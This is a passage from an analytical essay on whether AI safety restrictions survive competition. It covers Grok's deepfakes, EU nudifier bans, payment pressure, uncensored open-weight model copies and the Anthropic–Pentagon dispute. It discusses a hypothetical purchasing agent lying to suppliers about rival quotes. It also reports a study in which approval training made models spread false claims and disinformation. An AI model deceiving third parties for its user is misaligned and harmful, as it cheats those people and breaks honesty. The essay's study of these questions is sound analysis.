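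The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in December. The Commission had fined X €120 million a year earlier, but that was over its blue checkmarks. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department has since backed X's attempt to get the fine annulled. European regulators therefore also face political resistance from Washington.

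X therefore restricted Grok long before either investigation had produced a penalty, and the prospect of one may have been enough to make it act. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases it can ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw. Ten per cent of the $3.2 billion that xAI and X took in 2025 would be $320 million, though Ofcom might count the revenue differently. Bad publicity and the two national blocks may have mattered as much.

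The separate Grok chatbot still made such images after X had restricted Grok's account, which gives the legal explanation some support. Ofcom had no power to investigate the chatbot for this at the time because, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, the Online Safety Act didn't cover images generated that way. If xAI had acted because its customers disliked the images, it would have had reason to restrict both. The comparison is imperfect, because the pictures posted publicly on X were also the ones that attracted attention, and data protection regulators in Britain and Ireland had opened their own investigations.

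EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports on these risks had mentioned Grok. One of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

### Laws on intimate images

Most laws on sexual deepfakes apply to the person who shares the image or the site that carries it. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't ban the tools that make the images.

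Britain has a 48-hour rule too, and early in 2026 it made creating such an image a crime. The government also confirmed plans to ban nudifiers, tools that remove clothes from people in photographs. Burton noted in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes* that it was unclear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose system like Grok. In September Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against intimate images and deepfakes.

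Removal deadlines help people who know that an image exists, but they do nothing about images that people make and keep to themselves. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. Sites were hosting manipulated images of eight members. For 22, the researchers found pages that put the politician's biography or portrait next to a link to an AI tool, so that visitors could make the images themselves.

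The European Union has gone further by making a restriction a condition of sale. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell or operate AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Lawmakers had pushed for the ban since the Grok scandal, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. Besides nudifiers, the ban can apply to general image models whose makers haven't taken reasonable precautions. The precautions lawmakers had in mind are the same restrictions that some users try to escape. They include filtered training data, training to refuse, and classifiers that check requests and results, according to the law firm Paul Weiss's *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

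The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A nudifier with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €140,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business. An order to leave the market would hurt it more, if authorities could enforce it.

On the day the ban took effect, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The test used an AI-generated picture of a woman who doesn't exist. None of the ten sites rejected the picture, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main safeguard seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent. The test can't rule out that the sites block some photographs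 of real people, but nothing suggested that they do.

A test on the first day can't show whether the ban will work. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that the one site that had apparently gone offline was subject to Estonian law, which fits the idea that enforcement reaches nearby companies first. Eight of the ten sites are run from outside the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) reports that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had yet to appoint anyone to enforce the ban.

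The sites received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, 6.3 million of them from the EU. Even perfect enforcement in the EU would not affect about five-sixths of their visits.

### Payment firms and app stores

A website may depend on companies that a regulator can reach, even if the regulator can't reach the site itself. Mantzarlis found that the nudifier sites relied on mainstream firms such as Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta was carrying adverts for the platform behind one of the sites.

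Pressure from payment firms can change what a site hosts. Civitai is a site where people share models for making images, including sexual ones. In May 2025 its card processor stopped handling its payments because it allowed explicit AI content. Civitai had banned some extreme material in April, and it then banned models and images that imitated real people. 404 Media reported that Civitai had to do this to continue talks with specialist payment companies. The site still hosted pornography of invented characters.

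A site can lose all its revenue if its card processor drops it. If allowing some kind of content would raise a site's revenue by 8%, allowing it lowers the site's expected revenue once the chance of being dropped exceeds about 7%. For a site that gets 80% of its revenue from that content, the chance would have to exceed 80%. Payment pressure should therefore work well on general-purpose businesses and poorly on specialists, which can also take cryptocurrency, as Kriminal.ai does.

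Civitai's ban removed the models from its own site, but they stayed available elsewhere. In July 2025, 404 Media found that users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The ban's effect on use is unknown, because the number of copies doesn't show how many people kept using the models. But anyone looking for them at least had to find out where the copies were.

App stores have similar power over phone apps. Apple's rules forbid overtly sexual material, and Google's forbid apps that claim to undress people. A company that wants its chatbot in both stores therefore has a reason to restrict it, even if its users want fewer restrictions.

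Enforcement by the two app stores has been patchy. Bot Mutiny describes a test in which researchers posing as 13-year-olds downloaded 135 nudifying apps from them. It also reports a network of more than 400 apps and web domains that hid sexual deepfake generators behind ordinary tools such as pet photo editors. Apple removed 19 of the apps. Grok was still available in August 2026, when Apptopia was counting its US downloads. The European Commission has now sent formal questions to Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep nudifiers from spreading.

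Developers can also avoid the app stores by offering a bot on Telegram, where users can chat with it without installing a new app. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found that 110 of the GitHub applications built on uncensored models mention Telegram.

### Copies of open-weight models

All these controls are weaker when the product is a free file, because the person who alters an open-weight model may take no payments and need no app store. At least two of the nudifier sites were sending photographs to a model they labelled as Alibaba's Qwen. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's rules to cover such misuse explicitly.

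Hugging Face is the obvious place to intervene because it hosts so many of the files. Lin and colleagues say that uploading uncensored models violates its content policy, but that it acts only when users report one. It had flagged about 1,900 of the 11,598 uncensored models they identified (16.5%), which isn't the same as removing them. A third of the models, more than 3,800, had also spread to five other leading platforms and would still be available there if Hugging Face deleted its copies.

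Developers could also limit supply by enforcing their licences, but only to a limited extent, because they would first have to find a seller worth suing. At least a quarter of the open-weight uncensored models behind the commercial websites in the same study were being used in breach of their licences.

The main obstacle to removal is copying. 10a Labs found that other people had repackaged each original uncensored model an average of 2.4 times. Suppose a site removes a share r of these repositories at random. A model with one original and n copies then stays available with probability

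1 − r^(n + 1).

The table compares a model that has two copies, which is close to the average, to one that has nine. Nine is typical of the account huihui-ai, whose 192 originals had about 1,800 copies.

| Share of repositories removed | Chance that a model with two copies survives | Chance that a model with nine copies survives |
|---|---|---|
| 16.5% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
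| 90% | 27.1% | 65.1% |
| 99% | 3.0% | 9.6% |

Removal would thus eliminate obscure models long before popular ones. The calculation underestimates how much a site could remove, because it assumes that files are removed at random. Many copies name their parent model, and a site could follow those links to find them, as Lin and colleagues did. The calculation also ignores other sites and the copies on people's own computers, which would make removal less effective than calculated.

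Copying is a better target for enforcement because three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 repackaged copies. Closing those accounts would remove about 4,200 files and reduce the average from 2.4 copies per original to 1.1. Application developers mostly use models in these ready-to-run formats, so losing the copies would affect them more than losing the same number of originals.

Triangle104, one of the three accounts, had published 936 copies but disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs reports that copies of the account's models persist elsewhere, though it doesn't say how many. Closing RichardErkhov, another of the three, would mostly remove other kinds of models, because only 6% of its more than 26,000 models are uncensored.

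If the dominant account that repackages uncensored models were closed, the gap in supply might not last. The account dominates more because its service is efficient than because the work takes rare skill. More than 1,000 accounts repackage these models, and much of the work is automated, so others could take over its requests.

Hosting sites can make uncensored models harder to find but not unavailable. The added difficulty could still reduce use considerably. The growth of one-command installation suggests that many users have only a weak preference for fewer refusals. If so, some will give up when the file is no longer where they expect it, though a criminal with a strong motive will keep looking.

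### Objections to enforcement

Removing every uncensored model would obstruct a lot of legitimate work. Of the applications it found, 10a Labs judged 25% explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous, meaning they could serve malicious or legitimate purposes. The ambiguous ones may include security testing tools. The verification programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic are an alternative only for researchers willing to identify themselves.

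Some people run a model at home so that no company can read what they write, and a crackdown on uncensored models would affect them even if they never asked for anything harmful. Laws that ban particular outputs mostly avoid this problem. The EU ban covers realistic sexual images of identifiable people and the abuse of children, so it does not affect someone drafting a murder scene on a laptop.

Checking compliance raises its own privacy problem. Mantzarlis argues that regulators need either full visibility into how nudifiers process uploaded pictures or legal protection for tests that use real photographs donated for the purpose. Full visibility could expose victims' photographs to more people, so protecting tests with donated photographs seems preferable.

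After Ofcom opened its case, Musk objected that the UK wanted to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). That objection has force against rules on fiction or political opinion, where the main interest at stake is the speaker's. It is much weaker here, because the woman in the photograph also has an interest and was not asked for her consent.

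Even people who accept the aim of the EU ban can object to the method. The digital rights group EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban and used the wrong procedure when the AI Act already provided a proper one. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new prohibition or only needed to enforce its existing rules.

The hardest objection to answer is that a few payment companies can decide what a legal website may sell, without publishing their reasons or hearing an appeal. Weidmann makes a similar complaint about AI companies, and people who wouldn't trust Anthropic to set the limits have no obvious reason to trust a card processor.

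A regulator is more accountable than a payment firm. Ofcom has to gather evidence and hear the company's side, and a court may cut off payments only if that is proportionate and prevents significant harm. But Ofcom had gone ten months without a provisional finding, while Civitai changed its rules within days of losing card payments. Governments that rely on private firms get faster results but lose some of that fairness. Court orders directed at payment firms, which British law already allows, look like the best compromise if courts can issue them quickly.

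### Which restrictions hold without outside pressure

Restrictions on sexual images of real people seem to need outside pressure the most. xAI, Civitai and the nudifier sites are very different businesses, yet xAI and Civitai tightened their rules only under pressure, and most of the nudifier sites hadn't tightened theirs when the EU ban began. We would expect this from the argument about harm to third parties.

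Other restrictions have lasted though no law specifically requires them. OpenAI shelved its adult mode, and Anthropic kept its restrictions on dangerous biology when it narrowed Fable's filter. Even Abliteration won't produce text about self-harm. It also refuses to write sexual material about children, but this is weaker evidence because that material is illegal in many countries.

All of these companies face some legal risk, however. OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over deaths, and a developer whose model helped someone make a weapon could expect many more. So the evidence supports only the limited claim that large developers will keep some restrictions the law doesn't require, at least while they have a reputation, investors and business customers to protect. Someone who uploads an altered model anonymously has none of these to protect, and the alteration may remove any of the original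 model's restrictions.

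## Whether the evidence carries over to agents that act for their users

Most people who look for less restricted models want text and images. They ask for erotic fiction, companions and roleplay, and less often for malware. Whether constraints on AI agents survive depends instead on how much users gain when an agent mistreats other people on their behalf. A person can want a chatbot that writes anything and still want the agent that handles their invoices to be honest. If these two preferences are mostly unrelated, a rise or fall in demand for uncensored models would be weak evidence about whether constraints on agents will survive.

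This objection is easiest to see when restrictions are grouped by who gets hurt if a developer drops them.

| What the restriction protects | Example of a refusal | What the user gains without it | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, or the seller's name | Playing a romantic partner | Enjoyment | The user and the seller |
| Other people, from content | Undressing a woman in a photograph | An image | The woman |
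| Other people, from an agent's conduct | Lying to a supplier about a rival's price | Money | The supplier |

Most of the demand is for removing restrictions that protect the user or the seller's reputation. Among the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues identified, about eight times as many were advertised for adult roleplay as for offensive cybersecurity. Buyers and sellers can largely settle such restrictions between themselves, because they bear most of the consequences. This does not hold when the harm falls on someone else, and the main evidence on what happens then is Grok's generation of images that digitally undressed people. There is very little evidence about restrictions on what agents do.

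The categories of content and conduct overlap. People who bought WormGPT and its successors to write phishing emails wanted something close to a dishonest agent, since an agent could also send the emails. But these buyers were already criminals, and the larger question for agents is what law-abiding companies will buy when an agent with fewer ethical constraints earns them more.

### A lie on every order

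A small company's purchasing agent might negotiate 200 orders a year, worth $5,000 each. A less restricted agent could invent a cheaper quote from a rival supplier and get 3% off the price an honest agent would pay, saving $150 an order, or $30,000 a year.

By comparison, someone whose chatbot refuses a request twice a month, and who would pay $1 each time for an answer, would value escaping those refusals at $24 a year. Few people would change products for $24, but a company might go to a lot of trouble for $30,000. The s in the share-growth formula could therefore be much larger for agents than it has been for chatbots.

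The company's owner may try two agents for a month and keep the one that spends less without reading the negotiations, and so could choose a deceptive agent without wanting anyone deceived. Chatbot users know when a model has refused them, but a user who profits from an agent's lies may never find out about them. If the company passes its savings on to customers, its honest competitors face the same pressure as Shleifer's factory owner.

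### What the supplier can do about it

When an agent negotiates with a supplier for its user, the supplier has money at stake and can check what the agent tells it, whereas a user who asks a chatbot for a story is dealing with nobody else.

Let g be what the user gains from a lie and p the chance that the other party discovers it. Let F be the future profit the user loses if the other party then refuses to deal, and D the legal cost. If the user keeps the gain either way, lying pays when

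g > p × (F + D).

For the purchasing agent, g is $150. Suppose keeping the supplier is worth $4,000 to the company and there is no legal cost. Lying then loses money if the supplier discovers more than 3.75% of the lies. At 5%, each lie costs the company $200 on average, which is more than g, so the company is better off buying the honest agent. A legal cost of $2,000 for each discovered lie would lower the threshold to 2.5%.

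Users could even come to pay for a restriction. If a developer runs the agent on its own servers and can vouch that it never invents price quotes, suppliers can trust the quotes it cites and may offer it better terms. This works only if the user can't switch the restriction off. If a company runs an open-weight model on its own computer, suppliers have no such assurance, because they can't tell what the company has altered.

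These checks work only if the victim is a party to the deal. If two sellers' agents quietly agree to keep prices high, both owners gain, and the shoppers who pay more have no chance to refuse. The checks are also weak in one-off sales to strangers, where F is close to zero. Conduct restrictions should therefore hold up best in long business relationships and worst where the victim is a stranger or is outside the deal.

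### Free models don't have to make a profit

Another reason to doubt that uncensored models are a good test is that most are free and hobbyists make them. Alchian's argument works because firms that lose money disappear, but an altered model can stay on Hugging Face for years without earning anything. The survival of thousands of uncensored models is therefore weak evidence that permissiveness is profitable.

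The objection also means that permissive agents wouldn't necessarily fail just because permissive chat seems to bring in little money. A hobbyist pays for roleplay out of their own pocket, whereas a company can pay for an agent out of what the agent earns or saves.

Volunteers respond to other rewards, such as attention, requests and the satisfaction of acting on a principle. Those rewards favour a low refusal rate, which is easy to measure and advertise. A model's behaviour over a long negotiation is much harder to demonstrate, so volunteers have less reason to compete on it.

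Free models can still supply a commercial market, since a company that wanted a ruthless agent could start from an abliterated model. But abliteration only makes a model more willing to lie when told to, not better at negotiating or at keeping its lies consistent over 50 messages. Those skills would probably require a large, capable model, which costs money to run, so profit would matter again.

### Models trained to win customers

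Competition could also make agents less honest without anyone choosing a permissive model. A company might train an ordinary restricted model to win customers and end up with one that misleads them.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful and keep to the source material.

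GPT-4o mini simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, each with its own biography. Every character read two messages based on the same source, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model further on the message that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict the characters' comments. Each trained model then competed against the version without this training on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and GPT-4o checked the messages for problems such as false claims.

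The table gives results for the second method, which usually produced larger gains. A 50% win rate would mean that training made no difference.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Problem measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | False product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | False product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
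| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts also rose for both models. The only exception to the general rise was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate.

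One product was a case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model's pitch didn't include what the case was made of. After the first kind of training, the pitch mentioned its "high-quality materials". After the second, it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, which was not in the product description.

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The run with the 6.3% sales gain had a 5.7% rise in deception. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. It could easily be noise, because repeating the same check three times on the untrained model gave deception rates from 1.8% to 2.5%. For elections, the abstract pairs one model's vote figure with the other model's disinformation figure.

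Qwen's social media result is much stronger. Its false posts rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49, a far larger change than the variation between repeated checks, and its popularity rose in the same run.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined by age, sex, income and similar facts rather than by biographies. The trained models again beat their untrained versions. False product claims rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change overall and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. How dishonest a model becomes therefore depends partly on the audience it is trained to please.

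A simulated audience is enough to show that training on approval can make a model less honest even when its instructions forbid lying, but not how far this would go in a real market, because its members couldn't check the model's claims. A simulated shopper who chooses a case because it is described as silicone never receives it, so they can't return it or leave a bad review if the description is false.

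El and Zou also tested one of their models on people. In 925 comparisons of product descriptions, participants preferred the trained Llama's version 56.2% of the time, which almost exactly matched the simulation's prediction. This is good evidence that the trained model was more persuasive, but the participants weren't spending money or receiving a product either, so they couldn't punish a seller for a false claim. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to reject fabrications.

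They also argue that the simulation will become more realistic if people let AI agents shop for them, because real customers would then be models too. That may be right, but a shopping agent could look up the manufacturer's specifications in seconds, which the simulated shoppers couldn't do. A more informative experiment would let buyers check claims, return goods and remember who had cheated them, and then measure whether the dishonest agents still earned more.

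The law gives companies some reason to prevent this drift. El and Zou note that the silicone claim could count as a deceptive practice under the US Federal Trade Commission Act, so a company that used such an agent would risk a real D in the condition above. Developers can also limit what customers train the models to do. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on campaign material, OpenAI's system rejected the job, but they found no comparable limit on training for sales or social media.

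A company might also worry that an agent that has learned to mislead outsiders, such as suppliers, will mislead the company too, for example about what it bought. El and Zou cite work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples began to behave deceptively in unrelated tasks.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful purposes"

In 2026 the Pentagon, a very large customer, rejected restrictions of this kind. Anthropic had been the first AI company to put a model on the Pentagon's classified networks, where analysts used Claude to sort and summarise intelligence. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

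In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave different reasons for objecting to surveillance and to fully autonomous weapons. He argued that surveillance could be lawful and still wrong, because the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but thought current models were too unreliable to control them.

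The Pentagon had threatened to drop Claude, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products within six months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain label, which the government normally applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal for the classified networks. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the lost contract's value at up to $200 million.

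The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" became official in early March. Lockheed Martin said it would look to other suppliers, while Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic outside defence (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*). Anthropic maintained that the label covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts and left the vast majority of its customers unaffected (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

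Replacing Claude took longer than the six months Trump had allowed. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quoted Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the change, as saying in September that about 90% of the work had moved. Michael said military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a BBC report cited in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

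### Did the restrictions go, or only the contract?

Anthropic kept its limits and lost the work, which is what would happen if competition removes restrictions. Amodei said that, as far as he knew, the two exceptions had never hindered the military's use of Claude. A seller may therefore lose a customer over a restriction the customer has never encountered, if the customer objects to a supplier having any say. This weakens the argument that restrictions survive because few buyers encounter them.

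The usual checks on bad conduct were also missing. A supplier who catches a purchasing agent lying can stop selling to it, but people whose records the government buys are not party to the contract, so they can't do the same. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model. It now uses models from several suppliers, which makes it much easier to replace one that refuses.

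OpenAI's role is harder to interpret, because it says it kept the same two limits and added a third. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out using OpenAI's models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The Pentagon can use the models only through the cloud, and OpenAI keeps control of the safeguards and has staff with security clearances involved. OpenAI argues that this protects the limits better than a usage policy would, and that autonomous weapons would need models running on the devices themselves, which the deal doesn't allow.

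The contract also lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused. In the published extract, the ban on directing autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic's exception didn't depend on Pentagon policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes wouldn't loosen it.

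The two companies' positions on surveillance ended up closer together. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause to their deal against deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, the practice Amodei had described. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* attributes the change to a backlash from the public and within OpenAI. Sam Altman admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

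Some journalists doubted that the limits meant much. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had offered no proof that the contract would uphold them, and Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claim about surveillance misleading at best. If OpenAI's safeguards work as described, most of the restrictions survived the change of contractor; otherwise, competition removed them within a day. The networks are classified, so outsiders have little chance of finding out which is true.

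Consumers reacted the opposite way from the Pentagon. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that Claude overtook ChatGPT that weekend as the most downloaded app in the United States. People also posted guides to deleting ChatGPT accounts. In the first week of March, Anthropic said more than a million people were signing up every day.

Some of them were evidently rewarding Anthropic for limits that would never affect their own use, much as buyers in the Swiss experiment paid extra for a product that harmed nobody. But a free account costs nothing, and bringing in $200 million would take about 830,000 people, roughly 12% of a week's sign-ups at that pace, each paying $20 a month for a year. Claude was also growing before the dispute, when its Super Bowl adverts lifted it from 42nd place into the App Store's top ten. Apptopia attributed more of its later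 growth to product improvements and advertising than to the dispute.

Anthropic could also afford to lose the contract. Amodei said the company had already given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A smaller developer that depended on the Pentagon might have given in, even if it strongly opposed surveillance.

Even so, the case is weaker evidence about agents than it seems. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent, and that Claude was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. The two sides argued mostly about future uses, so nobody measured how much the limits would have hindered the military in practice.

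The Pentagon also differed from an ordinary customer because it could punish a seller as well as leave it. In August a federal judge in California found that the government had punished Anthropic illegally, and she called the supply chain risk label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Only that freedom to choose another supplier resembles market competition. Lockheed Martin's departure doesn't, because the company was following the government's direction.

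In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions, together with the contract dispute, could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge thought that openly enforcing a restriction was not the kind of risk the law was meant to address. If the majority's reasoning stands, any developer that wants military work will have a reason to drop restrictions that its other customers may value. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November Morse thought the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).
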